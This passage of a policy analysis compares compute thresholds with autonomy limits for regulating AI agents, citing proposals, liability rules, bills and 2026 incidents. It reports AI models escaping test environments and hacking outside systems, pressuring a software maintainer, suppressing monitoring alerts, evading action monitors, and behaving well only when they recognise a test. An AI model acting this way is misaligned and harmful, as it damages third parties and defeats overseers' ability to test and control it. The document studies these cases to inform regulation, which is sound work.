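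Osogami's formula has the same weakness. If distance is only a difference in length, two sequences of equal length are at distance zero, so g must assign them the same risk. A thousand web searches would then be rated as dangerous as a thousand bank transfers. He mentions more detailed measures of similarity, but prefers length because regulators could apply it widely. Separate limits for each type of agent would reduce the problem, although much of the protection would then come from the list of permitted actions. A cap on the size of each payment would probably protect the accounts department better than a cap on the number of actions.

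The problems with the safety evidence are harder to fix. An agent with 20 possible actions can perform about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions, so regulators could not test them all and would have to rely on samples and experience. Osogami warns that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave well, or act harmlessly until a particular date after its release. Such an agent could also earn a higher limit under his rule by building up a good operating record.

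In a rival proposal, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) would measure three of an agent's tendencies instead of counting its steps: how rigidly it holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would measure these with probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, and use similar tools to turn each tendency up or down. Regulators could then set limits for particular industries and an absolute ceiling for all agents.

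Measuring a model's internal activity could distinguish an agent that stops at an obstacle from one that looks for a way around it. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that this works, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see that activity. A regulator would still need to know what the agent could access.

### Human checks and the cost of short limits

Any limit on autonomy relies on the person who steps in when the agent reaches it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent. Users who must approve each command or file change gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

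Anthropic has since moved many users to an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check caught dangerous commands more often in testing than manual review did. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents work longer without interruption, but the result is plausible if users are approving requests without reading them. Osogami's rule would still require a human at the limit. He asks for "careful supervision" at that point but doesn't explain how to keep it careful.

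Reviewers might pay more attention to checks if they were less frequent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. A limit of several hundred actions between checks would fit this style of supervision better than constant requests for approval. However, a reviewer checking that many actions at once might miss the one that mattered.

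Short limits have also become more burdensome now that agents can work for days. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day. With a limit of 1,000 actions, someone would have to step in about every 2 hours and 47 minutes, including at night, or about every 17 minutes with a limit of 100. Fifty such agents working on one project would use up a shared limit of 1,000 in just over three minutes.

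Raising the limit would be slow too. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 one action at a time, with a week of experience at each step, would take about 19 years. A regulator could take larger steps, but only by assuming a larger safety margin.

Osogami accepts that his proposal would slow the growth of autonomous agents and writes, "This is our intention." He argues that people can often correct their mistakes before they spread because they act slowly and on a limited scale, while agents can act too fast and too widely for this. The delay would be justified if long sequences of actions carried a real risk of extinction, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that tidies spreadsheets.

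### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) takes a position between a compute threshold and a limit on autonomy. It covers long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

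Cohen and colleagues' main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to choose actions that earn a reward. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to deceive them or take control from them. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognised a test would have reason to behave well, and a realistic test would give it a chance to escape. Cohen and colleagues therefore reject the kind of evidence that Osogami would accept for giving agents longer limits.

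Michael Cohen explained how the ban might work in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. Regulators would list the capabilities that might let an agent escape human control, then estimate the resources and type of training needed to produce them. He called FLOP a crude measure for this purpose and did not commit to a number, suggesting the safe level might be anywhere from 10 to the "20 something" to 10 to the "30 something". He expected the ban to catch some harmless systems and wanted to relax it once researchers could show that such agents were safe.

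Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans. He described the chatbots of the time as hybrids that had undergone some reinforcement learning but owed their strength to imitating human text. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a larger part of training, so fewer models would clearly qualify for the exemption.

Because the ban would apply before training, it would not depend on permissions that a customer grants later. It would still need a resource limit, which would become outdated as other compute thresholds do. It would also not cover the accounts-department agent unless the underlying model was powerful enough, even if the firm let the agent spend money freely.

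### Who is responsible for an autonomous system

The law on self-driving vehicles bases responsibility for what goes wrong on autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes the UK's rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. For civil claims, insurers compensate victims quickly and can then recover the money from the company at fault.

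Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on the range of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can access. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to shift to the developer. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears more of the responsibility.

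An important weakness in the comparison is that a firm can raise its agent's autonomy, for example by no longer requiring a clerk to approve payments above €1,000, whereas a driver does not normally redesign a car's software. If the firm's liability automatically fell as the agent's autonomy rose, the firm would reduce its liability by removing a safeguard. Interface recognises this risk and would still expect users to take care in choosing and overseeing an agent. It also notes that UK law requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they go on the road, while agents have no equivalent requirement. It adds that measuring an agent's autonomy remains an open research problem.

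Some shift in responsibility may still be necessary, because deployers often lack the knowledge and control that rules on deployment depend on. Reed and colleagues reached this conclusion after examining UK rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. The deployer may know only its own use of the model, and companies that adapt the model in between have only some of the information. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, and some risks appear only when several companies' components interact.

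Monitoring an agent more closely does not necessarily solve this, because a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its own decision. Reed and colleagues also point out that good monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a problem, which gives firms a reason to look less carefully. They analyzed the law and did not survey companies, so they can explain why the gap arises but not how often it leads to harm.

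They would keep the deployer primarily responsible while also making its suppliers subject to regulation. They also argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that the deployer must set technical limits on what the agent can do. Osogami's list of permitted actions would help, and the accounts department could probably write one, but the department would need the developer's help to show that long sequences of those actions were safe. A rule on autonomy would therefore put duties on developers too, and lawmakers would again have to decide which developers to cover.

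## Where the two views part, and the evidence so far

Whether lawmakers should use compute to decide which developers to regulate depends partly on facts, and evidence on several of them emerged in 2026. Supporters and critics of compute thresholds disagree about whether training compute still shows what an agent can do, whether serious harm can happen before anyone deploys a model, and whether a regulator can check compute more easily than an agent's actions.

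### Does training compute still show what an agent can do?

A company can get more out of a trained model without training it further. One way is to let the model try a problem many times. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is then:

1 − 0.95^n

The chance of getting a right answer rises from 5% with one attempt to about 92% with 50, if the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts use 50 times as much inference compute as one, but no more training compute. Repeated attempts only help if there is a reliable way to recognise a right answer, such as running tests on a program. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A model can also use more compute on a single attempt by reasoning for longer before it answers.

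Tools and memory help in other ways. The training data of the model in the accounts department can't include a supplier's change of bank last week. The model can look up the change if the firm lets it search the supplier records, and can use it in later tasks if it keeps notes. Tools also let an agent check its work, which matters in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If checking raises its success rate to 99.9% per step, that chance rises to 90%.

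In *Beyond Training*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026) concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Ansari suggests, as a possibility rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

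Ansari also writes that existing thresholds ignore inference. Neither the EU nor California counts the compute used when customers run a model, but the claim is slightly too strong for the EU, which does count compute used to generate synthetic training data.

Falling prices make this omission more important. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas the average rate would have produced a drop of about 47-fold. A firm with a fixed budget can now run many more agents, or give each many more attempts, and no compute threshold reflects the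 change.

However, Epoch AI's figures measure prices, which can fall because of cheaper chips or because of new models that took a lot of compute to train. The science test also consists of questions rather than long tasks with tools.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that extra inference compute mostly multiplies the ability a model already has. If a weaker model has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, 50 attempts raise it to only 0.5%, and reaching 92% would take more than 25,000. Training also affects how easily people can supervise a model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out their reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. Those improvements can come from better data and methods as well as from more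 compute.

Supporters can also change the threshold. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. But a higher threshold would exempt more small models that perform well by using extra inference compute.

A law could also count the compute used to run a model, but adding customers' use to the training total would mostly measure how popular the model was. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so customers' use of Llama 3.1 405B would match its training compute after about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. An agent that processed 10 million tokens on one project would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 4.5 million times less than the training did. To identify agents that do unusually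 well by using more computation, a law would need a separate threshold for compute per task, and the company running the agent would have to report that figure.

Researchers could test how much training compute still matters by taking models trained with different amounts of compute, giving them the same tools, permissions and inference budget, and then varying that budget. If the weaker models caught up at a cost an ordinary firm could afford, a threshold on training compute would be a poor guide to agents. If they stayed far behind on the most dangerous tasks, the threshold would still work as a first filter. Ansari considers thresholds useful as a first filter but insufficient by themselves.

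### Can serious harm come before deployment?

Several incidents in 2026 happened during tests, not in commercial products. A law that applies only once someone deploys a model relies on little going wrong before then.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment it had designed to keep them off the internet. Two models, including the company's flagship, Sol, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Hugging Face concluded that the models were looking for answers to the test. It said they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

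California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

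*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their environment was real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

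In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, October 2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the institute can't be sure that they would behave as well outside a test.

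Supporters of capability thresholds can cite these cases because a much weaker model with the same access would probably have failed to break in. Leading models now take so much compute to train that the models involved were very probably above both the EU's and California's thresholds. A law on deployment might not have applied, because only the organisation testing the models gave them access.

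Critics can cite the same cases because the models could have done little damage without software tools, an outside connection and time to act with no person checking each step. A shared limit of 1,000 actions, of the kind Osogami proposes, would have stopped the 700 agents after about 14 seconds if each took one action every ten seconds. This assumes the agents could not have got around the limit, and OpenAI's models had already got past one set of controls.

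In the three sets of tests, OpenAI tried to keep its models offline and failed, Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and the UK institute allowed access deliberately. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the Anthropic and UK incidents. OpenAI had already set tight permissions, but whether they held depended on the models' capability. A regulator that limits autonomy therefore also needs to know how capable a model is.

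The British replays also suggest that a model's tendencies matter separately from its capability and permissions. The newer models attacked less in the same scenario, and there is no obvious reason to think they were less able to. Neither a compute threshold nor a limit on permissions would account for this difference.

None of the reported harm came close to the scale in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The incidents show that AI systems can harm outsiders before or outside commercial deployment, but not that they can do so on that scale. Rerunning the tests in secure copies of the test environments, using weaker and stronger models with different levels of access, would show more clearly how much capability and access each contribute.

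Bonta sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no compute or autonomy trigger. He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. Such a lawsuit can change what a company does next, but only after the harm has happened.

### Which can a regulator observe?

Training compute should be fairly easy to observe, because a large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity and its size is a single number. In practice, regulators rely on developers to report that number. Ansari wrote that, as of April 2026, none of the EU, the US or the UK had an independent technical way to check that reported figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant training run.

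Some checks are already possible. Cloud companies record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software that examines signs such as power consumption and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who try to disguise their work, and cloud records do not cover companies that use their own data centres. Chips that count their own operations could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

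Agents' actions can also leave records. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI in use and rated 15 as having a commercial technical basis, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. This supports critics who think rules on use are practical. But the rating doesn't show that the technology is reliable enough for a regulator. It applies only if the company running the model cooperates and users have limited skill, and Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state.

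The ratings are based on evidence from four vendors and are less relevant to models that people run on their own hardware. A second person rated seven of the 20, giving the same rating on five and a more cautious one on the other two. Monitoring how people use a model also intrudes more on their privacy than monitoring how a developer trains it.

If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, there would be about 15 million actions to check after two and a half days. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August, Stan reported. If all 36 read one action a second for eight hours a day, they would need about three working weeks to read them all, so they would have to let software choose which ones to look at.

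Monitoring software may miss things or stop working. According to Boone, Bonta notes in the lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that when models were told to escape weak simulated test environments, recent ones slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. A law that relied only on records of actions could therefore become less effective as models improved.

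For now, European regulators depend heavily on companies for both kinds of information. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

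Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. Authorities that regulate use may be even less prepared. 高 reported that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their main contact point for market surveillance by March, although the deadline was the previous August.

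Legal powers can reveal more than voluntary disclosure. Xinhua reported Bonta's allegation that OpenAI had made public only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. If that is correct, the company had records of the incidents it did not disclose.

Compute is probably easier for an outsider to verify than an agent's actions, because an auditor can check one figure against bills, chips and electricity use. Records of actions better show what an agent might damage, but companies can more easily leave things out of them. An auditor could measure this difference at a single company by comparing its declared compute with its invoices, and its agents' logs with the records of the services they contacted. Hugging Face, for example, carried out its own investigation of the intrusion.

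### Bills that combine the two triggers

American lawmakers have started writing bills that address both capability and autonomy. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the federal SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In the announcement, Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" as a reason for the bill (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

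California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, with Bonta as a sponsor (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). An earlier federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to the office of Congressman Lieu, one of its sponsors.

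| Bill | Whom it covers | Limits on compute or capability | Rules on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers of frontier models | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into developing them | Specified levels of human oversight |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (introduced in California) | The five labs "moving fastest", not yet named | A cap on the share of compute used for AI that improves itself | A wait before a new model may help train others |
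| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced in Congress) | The largest developers | Applies to their most powerful systems | Emergency powers if a system evades shutdown or hides its abilities |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would cover some of the period that deployment rules miss. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

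Two rival federal bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to test models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the average rate Epoch AI reports, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score would fall about 47-fold in that time.

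The Californian bill uses compute to limit autonomy. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every three months.

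Because the cap is a share of a lab's computing power, the permitted amount would grow as the lab used more. Under a hypothetical 10% cap, a lab that used 10^27 FLOP in a month could devote 10^26 to self-improvement, and one that used 5 × 10^27 could devote 5 × 10^26. The state could lower the cap, but it would also have to decide which work by an AI system counts as self-improvement. Fixing a fault in training software might count, and so might designing a whole training run. Covering the five fastest labs would avoid a fixed compute threshold that becomes outdated, but it would leave out a sixth lab with an equally dangerous model.

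Newsom's position has also changed since the SB 1047 veto. In November, he recommended baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Some lawmakers want to go further than a cap, and a package also introduced on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

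The three bills in the table would still place their main duties on leading developers. A firm that lets an AI agent pay its invoices would not have to go back to having a clerk approve the payments, although a supplier harmed by the agent might have a claim against the model's developer under the SAFE AI Act.
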